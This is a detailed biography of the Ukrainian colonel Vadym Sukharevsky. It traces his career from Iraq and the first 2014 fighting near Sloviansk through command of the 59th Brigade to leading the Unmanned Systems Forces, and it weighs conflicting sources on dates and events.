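# Vadym Sukharevsky: military career from the Donbas war to the Unmanned Systems Forces and the Marine Corps

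## Service before 2022: Iraq, the first fighting in Donbas and the marines

Vadym Sukharevsky (born 6 October 1984), callsign Borsuk ("Badger"), is a colonel in the Armed Forces of Ukraine and holds the country's highest title, Hero of Ukraine. He was the first commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch. President Volodymyr Zelensky approved him as commander of the Marine Corps on 4 December 2026, according to Mukachevo.net's *Закарпатець Вадим Сухаревський стане командувачем морської піхоти ВМС ЗСУ* (2026).

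A company usually has around a hundred soldiers, and several companies form a battalion. MilitaryLand's *503rd Marine Battalion* lists the strength of the marine battalion Sukharevsky led as 250 to 500 people. A brigade combines several battalions with artillery and support units and has several thousand soldiers. An army corps directs several brigades, and Ukraine was still creating new corps in 2025. A branch is a part of the armed forces built around one kind of fighting. A regional command, such as Operational Command East, runs Ground Forces units in one part of the country. The Marine Corps is Ukraine's entire naval infantry, while the 30th Marine Corps is a combat formation within it. The relevant officer ranks, from lowest to highest, are senior lieutenant, captain, major, lieutenant colonel and colonel.

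### Early service and officer training

Sukharevsky comes from Berehove in Zakarpattia, Ukraine's westernmost region, and went to a boarding lyceum in nearby Mukachevo that gave its pupils extra military and physical training. He told the news channel 24 Канал that he counts his time in uniform from 1999, when he was at the lyceum (*Першим прийняв бій з Росією*, 2024, updated December 2026). He then served as a conscript. In Ukrinform's *Vadym Sukharevsky, Commander, Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024), he recalled going to the draft office before he was summoned. A neighbour who worked there offered him a comfortable place in the signals troops, but he wanted to join the special forces. When he heard that they took no conscripts, he settled for the airborne troops.

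He then signed a contract and went to Iraq with the 6th Separate Mechanised Brigade, part of Ukraine's contingent in the US-led coalition. Before War After's *Vadym Sukharevskyi*, an online catalogue entry, gives the dates of the deployment as February to October 2004. He took part in the defence of the city of Al-Kut against the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia. Sukharevsky dates the Ukrainian army's first large battle in Iraq to 6 April. A speaker's biography, NCMBC's *Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi ("Badger")*, lists him as fighting alongside American troops in Operation Iron Saber.

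After Iraq he entered the Institute of Land Forces in Lviv, where he studied the command of airmobile units (air-transported infantry) and graduated in 2009. In 2011 he became a senior lieutenant and took command of a company in the 80th Separate Airmobile Regiment, which later became the 80th Brigade. The regiment's commander, Viktor Kopachynskyi, rated him one of its two best company commanders, but Sukharevsky disobeyed him under fire in 2014.

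### Semenivka, 13 April 2014

On the morning of 12 April 2014 Igor Girkin, a Russian whom Ukrainian sources describe as a colonel in Russia's security service, the FSB, led 52 armed men into Sloviansk, a town of about 110,000 on the main road from Kharkiv into Donbas. They seized the police station and then the local office of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), and gave the weapons they found to about a hundred local supporters. Militarnyi's *And So Began Sloviansk*, the most detailed reconstruction of these events, describes Girkin's men as "volunteers" with combat experience, many of whom had just taken part in the seizure of Crimea. The Russian authorities were using them, but they were not regular Russian troops.

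Kyiv sent special units overnight, along with Sukharevsky's 3rd company, which had driven across the country from Lviv and was stationed near Luhansk airport. The company arrived in six armoured personnel carriers and parked by the main road at Semenivka, on the edge of Sloviansk. His deputy at the time, Ivan Mykhailetskyi, described the morning in *History of first battle near Sloviansk on April 13, 2014 through eyes of soldier* (Ahieiev, 2024). At about eight, the mayor, Nelia Shtepa, came to talk to the senior officers there, including Kopachynskyi and several SBU officials. Kopachynskyi then lined up the company and told it to drive through the town as a show of presence. He forbade the soldiers to fire without his command, put a round in the chamber or even insert a magazine.

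At about nine, six men of Alpha, the SBU's special operations group, drove past in two cars. They had been inspecting the militants' checkpoints without any armour of their own. When they saw the carriers, they pulled in to coordinate. A white Renault Logan, which Girkin's men had seized from a security firm before dawn, then stopped beside the clearing. At least four men in camouflage got out and started shooting at close range. A second group fired from a belt of trees across the road, which Mykhailetskyi places 300 metres away. Lieutenant Colonel Andrii Dubovyk of Alpha, who was shot in the chest, remembered the attackers having three cars instead of one. Captain Hennadii Bilichenko of the SBU died in the fight, and the Donetsk Regional State Administration's *April 13, 2014* (2026) names three other officers who were seriously wounded.

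The paratroopers climbed into their carriers and held their fire. Sukharevsky reported to Kopachynskyi and, according to Mykhailetskyi, was again told not to shoot. An SBU man ran up to Mykhailetskyi's carrier with a grenade and threatened to throw it inside unless the crew started shooting. Mykhailetskyi radioed his company commander and got no answer. Then Sukharevsky's carrier, which had been last in the column, stopped in front of a Volkswagen minibus to shield it and fired its heavy machine gun at the trees. The militants had no weapon that could stop an armoured vehicle, and they withdrew.

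Sukharevsky has given two different accounts of who opened fire. In People's Project's *Risking their lives, they called us begging to come back*, a reprint of an interview with the news site Obozrevatel, he says he watched armed men advance in twos and threes, asked his gunner what he was staring at and told him to shoot with both of the vehicle's guns. But RBC-Ukraine's *First to open fire in 2014* quotes him as saying that he took the gunner's place so that he would bear all the responsibility, and decided "to open fire myself".

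The gunner, Mykola Lavrenchuk, gave his own account in Censor.NET's *What f#ck are you watching* (2026). He said he was at his post in the carrier with an unloaded gun when Sukharevsky shouted the order over the radio. He loaded as fast as he could, then fired a warning shot and several aimed bursts. Mykhailetskyi, the Donetsk administration and the journalist Yurii Butusov, in *On April 13, 2014, near Sloviansk, for first time in war* (2024), also put Lavrenchuk at the gun. Most likely, Sukharevsky gave the order and Lavrenchuk fired. 24 Канал describes Sukharevsky as both sitting in the gunner's seat and swearing at his subordinates to shoot, which seems to combine the two stories.

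The accounts agree that Sukharevsky acted against orders but differ on whose. Mykhailetskyi and Butusov name Kopachynskyi, Militarnyi mentions only the higher command, and Euromaidan Press' *Marine Commander Sukharevsky* attributes the order to the General Staff. They differ more seriously over what Kopachynskyi did once the shooting began. According to Butusov, he gave no commands, in which case Sukharevsky broke a standing ban that his superior had failed to lift. But Mykhailetskyi, who was also there, remembers a fresh refusal, and Sukharevsky remembers hearing "Don't shoot!!!" over the radio. Their memories suggest that Sukharevsky had heard the ban again minutes or seconds before he broke it. Kopachynskyi went unpunished, according to Butusov, but lost command of the brigade a few months later and moved to the National Guard in 2015.

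Sukharevsky was the first Armed Forces officer in Donbas to order his men to fire on Girkin's fighters, and Lavrenchuk was the first Armed Forces soldier to do so. Alpha's men, who belonged to the SBU and not the Armed Forces, were already shooting back before the carrier moved. Militarnyi concludes that Dubovyk shot Ruben Avanesyan, the only dead militant whose name is known. The Donetsk administration credits Lavrenchuk with the first shots "among the Ukrainian Armed Forces personnel", which fits the evidence better than the usual headline that Sukharevsky was the first to open fire.

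The Russian channel LifeNews instead reported that the Ukrainian nationalist group Right Sector had attacked local militia, and that Ukrainian paratroopers had used a carrier to drive Right Sector off. But on 14 April the SBU published an intercepted call in which Girkin described the ambush as his group's work. Mind.ua's *Vadym Sukharevskyi is appointed Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) mistakenly dates Sukharevsky's first battle to 13 May, a month after the call became public. Ukrinform's *Start of anti-terrorist operation in eastern Ukraine announced five years ago* (2019), like every other dated account, dates the attack on Alpha to 13 April.

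### Luhansk and the wound near Krasne

Two days after Semenivka, the company was fighting for checkpoints on the north-eastern edge of Sloviansk. Alpha and National Guard special forces advanced behind its carriers, whose heavy machine guns pinned the defenders down. Mykhailetskyi recalled that the company held its positions there until almost mid-June, when air force transports flew it to Luhansk airport. Enemy fire turned back the first attempt, but the company landed on 13 June. The following night, a missile brought down another transport carrying soldiers of the 25th Brigade.

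The enemy had surrounded the airport. Sukharevsky described relying on air-dropped food and ammunition and digging holes to collect rainwater to drink. Asked which battle he remembered first, he named Heorhiivka, a village a few kilometres to the west, because taking it opened the only road to the airport. He also claimed the capture of seven settlements in one week, with four men wounded and none killed, during a push to join up with the 95th Brigade and split the two separatist "republics" from each other.

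By 13 August 2014 Ukrainian forces had cut the last supply road into Luhansk, and Sukharevsky's company held heights overlooking it near the village of Krasne. He described the fighting that followed to Butusov (2015), in *Aug. 16-17, 2014. 80th Airmobile Brigade engages in battle with Russian troops*. A caption there calls him commander of the whole brigade, but the text correctly says he led the 3rd company. He saw armoured vehicles come out of the woods with infantry moving behind them in good order, decided that they were Russian regulars, and called in mortars. Some hours later rocket artillery hit his position. One rocket landed in a dugout and killed nine of his men and a tank crewman.

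The next morning he went out with three soldiers to look at another hill, and met seven men in matching uniforms about 30 metres away. Both sides fired. Three bullets hit the plate in his body armour, which held. Then a supporting group opened fire with machine guns and grenade launchers, and a grenade exploded beside him and badly injured his leg. His deputy sent the carriers forward without waiting for an order, and the others got him out under their covering fire. 24 Канал also reports that a fourth bullet hit him in the leg and that he was unconscious when he left the field, but he mentioned neither detail to Butusov.

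Biographies, including those in 24 Канал and Before War After, usually date the wound to 16 August 2014, but Sukharevsky himself said the 18th in the People's Project interview. His 2015 account, the earliest and by far the most detailed, puts the wound on the morning after the rocket strike. Memory Book's *Oleh O Tiurikov*, a memorial record for one of the men killed in the strike, dates their deaths to 16 August. That makes 17 August the best date for the wound, and the biographies probably used the date of the strike by mistake.

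He was in hospital when his soldiers phoned to tell him of the withdrawal from the airport, which took place on the night of 1 September. That autumn he rejoined the company near the town of Shchastia. He also began a course at the National Defence University, where he studied until 2016, according to Before War After.

Sukharevsky received the Order of Bohdan Khmelnytsky, third class, on 19 July 2014, and the second class on 2 December 2016. He has said the first was for Sloviansk and the second for Luhansk airport. The dates are consistent with that, but the citation for the second, as Before War After gives it, refers in general terms to strengthening the country's defence and to Armed Forces Day, and does not mention Luhansk. The Lviv military academy's newspaper, Офіцер України (2014), lists him as a captain among graduates with the third-class order, so he was promoted from senior lieutenant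 in 2014.

### Battalion commander in the marines

In 2016 Sukharevsky moved from the paratroops to the marines and took command of a battalion of the 36th Marine Brigade near Mariupol, on the Sea of Azov. 24 Канал, RBC-Ukraine and Before War After call it the brigade's "1st linear battalion", while NCMBC and People's Project call it the 503rd Marine Battalion. Both names refer to the same unit. NCMBC places him at the 503rd from 2016 to 2021, the same years that the other biographies give for the 1st battalion. People's Project, a volunteer fund, names him as commander of the 503rd on the page of a campaign that raised about 2.6 million hryvnias ($95,000) for an infantry battalion of the 36th Brigade defending Mariupol. The battalion had earlier carried the numbers 701 and 500. It is separate from the 1st Feodosia Battalion, an older unit in the same brigade.

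Jakub Ber's *Personnel revolution in the Ukrainian armed forces* (2024), written for the Warsaw think tank OSW, calls Sukharevsky the "organiser and first commander" of the 503rd and traces the battalion's nickname, the Badgers, to his callsign. MilitaryLand dates the battalion from 20 July 2015, when he was still at the university. Both can be right if the unit existed mostly on paper for its first year. In that case, he built up the battalion after others had decided to create it.

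The battalion was permanently based in Mariupol, and its marines came from every region of Ukraine, including the occupied ones. Sukharevsky began using drones routinely as its commander. He told Ukrinform that he had a drone in the air for every mission and that his men never fired without correcting their aim from above. In 2017 they and Right Sector's volunteer corps began dropping grenades from drones on enemy soldiers. He joked at the time that this was "a weapon of terrorism", not of victory, though he found it effective.

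He was a major by the time Euromaidan Press interviewed him at 33. 24 Канал, Before War After and Mind.ua report that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel in June 2020. RBC-Ukraine reports that he became a colonel that year, which is wrong because he was still a lieutenant colonel in February 2022. It probably dropped the prefix that distinguishes *pidpolkovnyk* (lieutenant colonel) from *polkovnyk* (colonel).

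In 2021 he left the battalion to become chief of staff of the 35th Marine Brigade, the officer who runs a brigade's planning and daily work under its commander. He held the post for only months before taking command of the 59th Separate Motorized Infantry Brigade in early 2022. He was a colonel by 18 June 2022.

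## Command of the 59th Brigade, 2022 to 2024

The 59th Separate Motorized Infantry Brigade had just broken out of an encirclement on the lower Dnipro when Sukharevsky took command. The brigade belonged to the Ground Forces and had its home garrison at Haisyn, in Vinnytsia region. MilitaryLand's *59th Assault Brigade* dates its creation to 8 December 2014, when it was formed around three former volunteer battalions, the 9th, 10th and 11th. In 2022 it was the only Ground Forces unit defending Kherson region against the Russian invasion.

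### The retreat from Kherson region

The brigade was well below strength before the fighting began. Major General Andrii Sokolov, who led the defence of the south, said it had come out of Donbas in December 2021 to recover and had only about 60 per cent of its personnel. The Kyiv Independent's *General: Ukraine had only 1,500 soldiers in south* (2023) reports that he put the whole brigade at 1,300 troops. Ukrainska Pravda's *Reconstructing chronology of how Ukraine's Armed Forces prepared to defend the south* (2023), which draws on interviews with Sokolov and officers under him, says that 1,300 was the size of the brigade's core in the south and that other parts were training elsewhere. This second account fits the 60 per cent figure better, because 1,300 is less than half of a full brigade. Two of the brigade's artillery battalions were away on exercises, according to *Testimonies of Ukrainian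 Combatants as a Source for Studying the Kherson Defence Operation* (2024), in which the Kherson historian Serhii Vodotyka compares the testimony of a sergeant, a lieutenant and Sokolov.

The brigade's commander, Oleksandr Vynohradov, had to cover about 140 kilometres, 14 times the norm according to Ukrainska Pravda, with no unit on either side. He had surveyed the ground several times since November, but peacetime rules forbade his troops to dig positions on private land. Ten days before the invasion the brigade moved from a training ground near Mykolaiv to another in the Oleshky Sands, across the Dnipro from Kherson. Vynohradov then received an order to form a defensive line 70 to 80 kilometres away by six in the morning on 25 February, moving only at night. On the first night he sent out command posts, the mortars and some of the infantry. The tanks, the artillery and the remaining infantry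 were due to follow the next night, but Russia attacked in the morning.

Vynohradov said the Russians outnumbered him by 15 to 20 to one in people and equipment. The figures in the same article suggest a smaller but still very large gap, with just over 1,000 people, around 30 tanks and fewer than ten howitzers on his side against some 10,000 Russians with up to 120 tanks and about 100 artillery pieces. The officers had reason to stress how little they had, because the State Bureau of Investigation had been running a criminal inquiry into possible negligence in the south since April 2022. Vodotyka warns that the inquiry affects what soldiers say.

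Russian airborne troops landed by helicopter at the Antonivka bridge, the road crossing to Kherson, and trapped the brigade on the bank opposite the city. Two tank companies, under Dmytro Dozirchyi and Yevhen Palchenko, fought to reopen the bridge. Palchenko, the lieutenant in Vodotyka's study, recalled that the tanks cleared it by midnight and that the column behind them took up to two hours to cross.

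The 80th Brigade, in which Sukharevsky had once commanded a company, arrived to help hold the bridge. But other Russian units crossed the river by the Kakhovka dam, further upstream, and threatened to surround the defenders again. Palchenko ended up at Chornobaivka, just outside Kherson, with four tanks and no infantry. When he asked the brigade commander for infantry, the commander replied, "You're still here?" and told him to withdraw to Mykolaiv.

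Ber writes that the Russians had "crushed" the brigade. It had lost tanks, ground and, at times, control of its own units, but none of these accounts gives a casualty total, and enough of the brigade reached Mykolaiv to keep fighting there. Sokolov had sent the 9th Battalion, which he considered the best prepared, to another front to cover Melitopol. Its commander, Serhii Kotenko, died in action near Zaporizhzhia on 9 March. The brigade that Sukharevsky took over was therefore understaffed and scattered, but still a fighting unit.

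### When he took command

Vynohradov commanded the 59th Brigade on 24 February 2022, so Sukharevsky must have taken over after the invasion began. He was presumably still chief of staff of the 35th Marine Brigade then. Ber dates his appointment to March. RBC-Ukraine and OBOZ.UA's *Call sign "Badger"* (2024) say February, which would mean the last few days of the month, when the 59th was retreating from Kherson. 24 Канал says only that he took command a few months after he moved to the 35th in 2021.

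March is the better date for his appointment. The two outlets that give February were summarising his career when he was next promoted, and one of them, RBC-Ukraine, lists Wikipedia among its sources. They may also have misread the grounds for his Hero of Ukraine title, which date his part in the fighting from 24 February but include no date for his taking over the brigade. None of the four accounts cites the order appointing him, gives an exact day, or explains why Vynohradov left.

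### Rebuilding the brigade at Mykolaiv

Writing in February 2024, the analyst Ber credits Sukharevsky with quickly rebuilding the brigade and says it became one of the best in the Ukrainian Armed Forces. Ber gives no figures for recruits, vehicles or training, and there is little other evidence of how Sukharevsky rebuilt it.

Palchenko remembered the battles around Mykolaiv as better organised than those around Kherson, with units coordinating and mortars and artillery supporting the tanks. In his first battle there, breakdowns left only two tanks in action, but they fired all their ammunition in an hour and a half and the attack failed. Vodotyka does not date that battle, so the improvement may have begun under Vynohradov.

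The brigade also took in outside units, including Buzkyi Guard, a combined unit under Illia Zelinskyi, an officer from Mykolaiv. Another, Chosen Company, was made up of volunteers from the United States, Australia and other countries. It began in Ukraine's International Legion and later joined the brigade's reconnaissance company.

Sukharevsky described the job in a video published by General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Commander-in-Chief. He said soldiers were living in swamps and heat, among insects and snakes, under constant shelling. He also said a commander had to be a leader as well as a boss and had to set the rules of behaviour and daily life in the unit. Censor.NET's *Every soldier, every commander on front lines are titans*, which reports the video, calls him a brigadier general in its headline, but he was a colonel.

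From mid-March 2022, parts of the brigade held the front at Posad-Pokrovske, a village on the road between Mykolaiv and Kherson, alongside the 28th Mechanized Brigade. The 59th also helped retake several villages east of Mykolaiv, including Shevchenkove, Kotliareve and Kostiantynivka, though this claim seems to come from the brigade itself, in an interview Palchenko gave in June 2022. Some of those villages may have changed hands before Sukharevsky arrived.

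### Hero of Ukraine

Zelensky presented Sukharevsky with the Gold Star, the order that accompanies the title Hero of Ukraine, during a visit to forward positions in Mykolaiv region. According to the official account on the Vinnytsia regional administration's website, Sukharevsky had been fighting the invasion since 24 February 2022, and units under his command were carrying out missions in Mykolaiv and Kherson regions and inflicting considerable losses. The account names no particular battle and does not mention Semenivka. He received the title for commanding the 59th, not for his order to open fire in 2014.

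The account gives neither a date nor the number of the presidential decree. Mukachevo.net dates the award to 18 June 2022, and RBC-Ukraine also places it in June. OBOZ.UA gives 18 July, but probably has the month wrong, because Zelensky toured the front in Mykolaiv region on 18 June, which matches the setting of the ceremony. He could have signed the decree shortly before he handed over the medal.

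### The return to Kherson

Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south began at the end of August 2022, and Russia withdrew from Kherson and the rest of the right bank in November. The brigade had been fighting Russian forces there before they withdrew. In NikVesti's *The positions were well fortified*, Zelinskyi, whose unit was fighting as part of the 59th, recalled strong defences that Russian troops were unwilling to give up.

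The brigade's troops entered the village of Zelenyi Hai on the night of 9 November. Two days later, a video showed soldiers of its 9th Battalion raising the Ukrainian flag in Blahodatne, a village in Kherson region. By then, the battalion that Sokolov had sent towards Melitopol in February was back on the Kherson front.

By December, soldiers of the 59th were at the Antonivka bridge again, this time on the Ukrainian-held bank, facing Russian troops across the river. Charter 97's *Foreign Legion Fighters Show Spectacular Video Of Battle At Antonivsky Bridge* (2022) describes two fighters moving between the bridge's pillars in search of a firing position. Although the headline mentions a battle, the article describes only their cautious advance and graffiti on one of the pillars, so it is good evidence of the brigade's presence but not of any result.

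### The Donetsk front

After Kherson the brigade moved east to the area of Pisky, a contested and largely ruined settlement just west of Donetsk. It fought there through the summer of 2023, with its 11th Battalion and other units on the line between Pisky and Pervomaiske. By 8 September 2023 its troops had cleared the Russians from part of Opytne, a destroyed village near Donetsk airport. This was a small gain in a year when Ukraine had hoped for a breakthrough further south.

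Five days later Sukharevsky gave a 71-minute interview to Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. *Interview with Vadim Sukharevskyi* (2023) lists the brigade's work in Donetsk region, the counteroffensive and mobilisation among its subjects.

Chosen Company took part in reconnaissance and assaults during the 2023 counteroffensive. In July 2024, after Sukharevsky had left the brigade, The New York Times reported allegations by former members that soldiers of the company had killed Russian prisoners of war. That month the new Commander-in-Chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, also ordered an inspection of the brigade because of its recent losses. Bohdan Shevchuk had commanded the brigade since April. The inspection found problems in how the brigade was run but led to no criminal charges. Ber's praise was written five months earlier, so it applies to the brigade as Sukharevsky left it.

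### Drones in the brigade

Sukharevsky had already made drones a routine part of his marine battalion's work. In the 59th, the clearest sign of this interest was Magyar's Birds, a drone unit the brigade created in 2022. Robert Brovdi, callsign "Magyar", commanded the unit and later headed the Unmanned Systems Forces. Ber writes that Sukharevsky's support made the unit possible, and that he tried throughout the war to get drones used sensibly at every level of organisation.

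Magyar's Birds sometimes fought apart from the rest of the brigade. Brovdi's crews took part in the battle of Bakhmut, while the 59th's main front after Kherson was near Donetsk. By February 2024 the unit had grown into an independent battalion and was working with a group of marines. Sukharevsky also discussed the unit in his interview with Suspilne.

Beyond this, there is little evidence of how the brigade used drones under him. These accounts don't cover how many drones or crews it had, what they hit, or how its ordinary infantry battalions worked with them. The main evidence for his ability as a drone commander in these years is his backing for one very successful unit, which Brovdi ran. That experience is still relevant to his next post, because a branch commander's job is largely to find such units and give them people, equipment and freedom to work.

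He led the 59th until February 2024. The brigade came under his command again in January 2025, when it moved to the Unmanned Systems Forces. That March, the President of Ukraine's *The President Visited the 59th Unmanned Systems Brigade* (2025) described it as an assault brigade of unmanned systems.

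## First commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, February 2024 to June 2025

Sukharevsky left the 59th Brigade in February 2024 for a post in the high command, and four months later he took charge of the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF). Many accounts treat the two appointments as one, partly because the branch formed in stages.

### The order of events

Zelensky signed decree 51/2024 on 6 February 2024. It instructed the government and the General Staff to "explore" setting up a separate branch for unmanned systems, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Create Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024). On 10 February Zelensky announced two new deputies to Syrskyi, who had just become Commander-in-Chief. UNN's *Zelenskyy approves candidates for Deputy Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* reports that Sukharevsky was to handle unmanned systems and the wider use of drones, while Colonel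 Andrii Lebedenko took innovation and technology.

The other steps took until September 2024:

- 7 May: the government approved a draft presidential decree on creating the branch.
- 10 June: Defence Minister Rustem Umerov appointed Sukharevsky its commander.
- 11 June: officials presented the branch to the public in Kyiv.
- 25 June: the National Security and Defence Council backed the government's proposal, and Zelensky put the decision into effect with decree 382/2024.
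- 3 September: parliament passed law 11507, which added the USF to the legal structure of the Armed Forces.
- 16 September: Zelensky signed the law.

The branch's formal establishment is usually dated to 11 June. Janes (2024) and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (2024) both use that date, and in 2026 Zelensky made it the branch's official day. But the event that day was a presentation, as the Kyiv Independent's *'We set a precedent.' Ukraine officially presents Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) calls it, and the legal steps came later. CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector* therefore dates the branch's official establishment to September.

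Sources also differ slightly on the date of the June decree. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces have become a separate branch of the Armed Forces* gives 28 June, but Centre UA's *Presidential decree #382/2024 of June 25, 2024* gives 25 June. The Council made its decision that same day, according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky approves NSDC decision to create Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024).

Sukharevsky became commander in June 2024. Ukrinform's *Vadym Sukharevskyi appointed commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) quotes the General Staff's announcement, which cites the minister's order of 10 June. Some lists start his command on 6 February, before he became deputy commander-in-chief, and a photo caption in the Kyiv Independent's *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces replaced* calls him commander at a forum on 25 February. But UNN's *Sukharevsky*, a report on his speech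 at that forum, calls him deputy commander-in-chief and quotes him on forces "we are forming". The earlier date is understandable because he was leading the preparations from February.

### What a separate branch was meant to change

Ukraine already had many drone units, but most had developed from the bottom up. OSW (2025) counts more than 60 formations, including companies inside brigades and independent regiments. According to Long War Journal's *Ukraine's new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape*, these units got some of their equipment through crowdfunding, which favoured those with famous commanders and large online followings. Many were short of people, and good tactics spread unevenly.

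In his address on 6 February, which the presidential website published as *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch of forces* (2024), Zelensky called for permanent posts for drone operators, special units, effective training, a systematic record of experience and constant growth in production. The branch was to provide coordination, planning and logistics.

That spring, Sukharevsky explained his thinking to Kabachynskyi in *A Conversation with Ukraine's Deputy Commander-in-Chief*. He wanted a command that would collect the best methods for air, water and land and introduce them throughout the army. Widely seen videos of FPV (first-person-view) drones hitting tanks showed what particular crews could do, he said, but the front was 1,000 kilometres long. FPV drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through the drone's camera, usually to crash them into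 a target. As deputy he was already adding platoons and companies for ground robots, and he said specialised naval and long-range air units had been formed.

Drones were hard to supply because brigades lost so many. Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that an average brigade lost six Mavics, small commercial quadcopters, by day and about as many at night. In August 2024 he told Ukrinform that more than a hundred brigades were fighting. Together, these figures imply a need for over 1,000 replacement Mavics a day. He recalled that his own brigade had used 50 to 60 drones on an average day. On 20 August the government allocated 24 billion hryvnias (about $579 million) for drones. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) describes this as money for the defence forces as a whole, so it was not the USF's budget.

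The branch was to work with private schools and bring their training courses into one system. Sukharevsky also wanted common tactics for all units. Long War Journal added that the USF could help the state decide which of the many competing drones to buy, although Sukharevsky insisted that the variety was useful for now.

Control of drone units changed much less. The law put the USF in the same category as the Special Operations Forces and the Medical Forces, rather than with the Ground Forces, the Air Force and the Navy. In Censor.NET's *Units of Unmanned Systems Forces of Armed Forces of Ukraine*, Sukharevsky promised he would "in no case" take units from brigades at the front. His command would support those brigades and directly control only its own units. Military intelligence and the SBU had led the long-range attacks on Russia until then, and Long War Journal found it unclear how the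 USF would coordinate with them.

### Units, recruits and training

At the launch in June 2024, Sukharevsky said the USF had over 3,000 people. He planned to recruit 80 per cent of its personnel and pick the other 20 per cent, mainly experienced commanders, from existing units. He expected the USF to reach full combat capability by the end of the year.

Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that by the end of August more than a dozen USF units were fighting at the front, but the command staff was still taking shape. Asked whether many people wanted to join, he answered, "Not enough." The Armed Forces had also never had a system for training officers to command drone units. The USF had set up a training ground where troops practised with aircraft, ground robots and jamming operating at once, and it was writing courses on Ukrainian and foreign drones.

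CSIS reported that autumn that the USF had written a doctrine and regulations for units from squad to battalion. This is the clearest evidence that Sukharevsky delivered part of what he had promised, though it does not show how many brigades followed the new rules. CSIS also said the branch was in contact with 90 per cent of Ukrainian manufacturers and had "integrated" more than 170 unmanned systems into front-line operations. The second figure probably overstates the USF's role, because Sukharevsky used almost the same number in August for all the products Ukraine had authorised for combat, and many of those must have been in use before the branch existed.

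The USF had more units of its own than CSIS reported. CSIS wrote that it generally had no battalions apart from small experienced groups, but the 14th Regiment, which specialised in long-range strikes, had joined the branch in July 2024. Another important unit, Nemesis (later the 412th Regiment), flew heavy bomber drones. Its press service told Militarnyi, in *Nemesis Brigade From Unmanned Systems Forces to Receive Naval Drones*, that it had grown from a battalion to a brigade in less than two years, though the last part of that growth came after Sukharevsky left.

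The best-known drone units remained outside his command. In February 2025 Ukraine launched the Drone Line, which OSW describes as a grouping of the five most effective drone assault units. It belonged to the Ground Forces and included Magyar's Birds, the unit Sukharevsky had backed in the 59th Brigade. According to MilitaryLand's *K-2 and Birds of Madyar Transferred to Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025), Magyar's Birds and another leading unit, K-2, moved to the USF only around the start of September 2025. This was three months after he lost the post, so their results are not part of the USF's record under him.

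### The 59th Brigade joins the branch

The 59th Brigade joined the USF while Sukharevsky was in charge. MilitaryLand's *Reform of the 59th Motorized Brigade* (2025) reported on 24 January 2025 that the brigade had left the Ground Forces and become an assault brigade. It was an unusual addition to a drone command because it still had infantry to attack and hold positions. The USF's web page *The 59th Assault Brigade of Unmanned Systems "Steppe Predators"* describes a shift towards mobile assault groups, kamikaze drones and small-unit tactics.

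Days later, the brigade's 9th Battalion left to become a separate brigade. According to MilitaryLand's *9th Unmanned Systems Brigade has been formed* (2025), the whole battalion expanded and came directly under the USF. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian 9th Battalion Transitions to Drone Warfare Brigade*, only a drone component may have moved. Either way, the USF gained two brigades from Sukharevsky's old brigade within a week.

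However, Sukharevsky did not have full control of the 59th. In mid-May 2025 Colonel Oleksandr Sak replaced Bohdan Shevchuk as its commander. MilitaryLand's *59th Brigade has a new commander* (2025), citing Ukrainska Pravda, reports that Syrskyi made the decision himself, although Sukharevsky's relations with Shevchuk were also strained.

### Strikes inside Russia and behind the front

In early February 2025, Sukharevsky said that his units had carried out more than 220 long-range operations on Russian territory and launched more than 3,500 drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Unmanned Systems Forces conduct over 220 operations deep into Russia*. If all those drones flew in those operations, the average was about 16 per operation. The article's headline gives the period as six months, but Sukharevsky said he was summing up 2024, so the total may include attacks by units that had not yet joined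 the branch. The drone figure counts launches and doesn't show how many drones got through or what they destroyed.

In one joint operation in January 2025, the USF and the SBU attacked the Engels-2 airfield in Russia's Saratov region, Militarnyi reported. Later that month the 14th Regiment struck a pumping station on the Druzhba oil pipeline in Bryansk region. By March the regiment accounted for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the Armed Forces' deep strikes, making it the USF's most important long-range unit in this period. It had been carrying out such strikes since 2022, so Sukharevsky took over a working unit.

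Sukharevsky also said that, closer to the front, Nemesis had destroyed more than 15 Russian air defence systems in two months, including a Buk-M3 missile system 57 kilometres behind the line.

Syrskyi reported that drone operators had hit over 54,000 targets in December 2024. This figure almost certainly covers drone crews throughout the Armed Forces, although some news coverage attributed all of the targets to the USF. In July 2025 Syrskyi said that the USF had hit 19,600 targets in June, about a third of the total for all forces. That total is close to the December figure.

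### Projects he announced

In December 2024 Sukharevsky said that Ukraine would soon be able to shoot down Russian attack drones with a domestic laser called Tryzub ("Trident"). On 13 April 2025 the USF released the first footage of it in use, which shows it destroying an FPV drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. This confirms that a working device existed, but an FPV drone is far smaller than a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

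He also announced that Ukrainian troops had begun shooting down Shaheds with FPV drones, with real results. Crews were also using FPV drones against Russian reconnaissance aircraft, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine's FPV "air defenses" slash Russian drone reconnaissance capabilities*. Interceptor drones became a regular part of Ukraine's defence against Shaheds later in 2025, so he was right about where the technology was going, though this does not prove the results he described at the time.

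Progress at sea was slower. In August 2024 Sukharevsky promised that Ukraine would soon have "a strong argument at sea". In February 2025 he told the news project Donbas.Realii, in remarks reported by RBC-Ukraine, that his command was still developing its plans for naval defence and attack and would start practical work very soon. Nemesis announced its sea drone units only when it became a brigade, in late 2025. Military intelligence and the SBU had achieved most of Ukraine's earlier successes against the Black Sea Fleet.

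### Criticism of the branch

Centre UA, a Ukrainian civic organisation, objected to the time it took to create the USF. Zelensky had asked the government for proposals in February, then in June asked for another set to send to parliament. Centre UA argued that he could have consulted the General Staff and submitted the bill himself. Despite the delay, Sukharevsky recruited personnel and took over units before the law passed.

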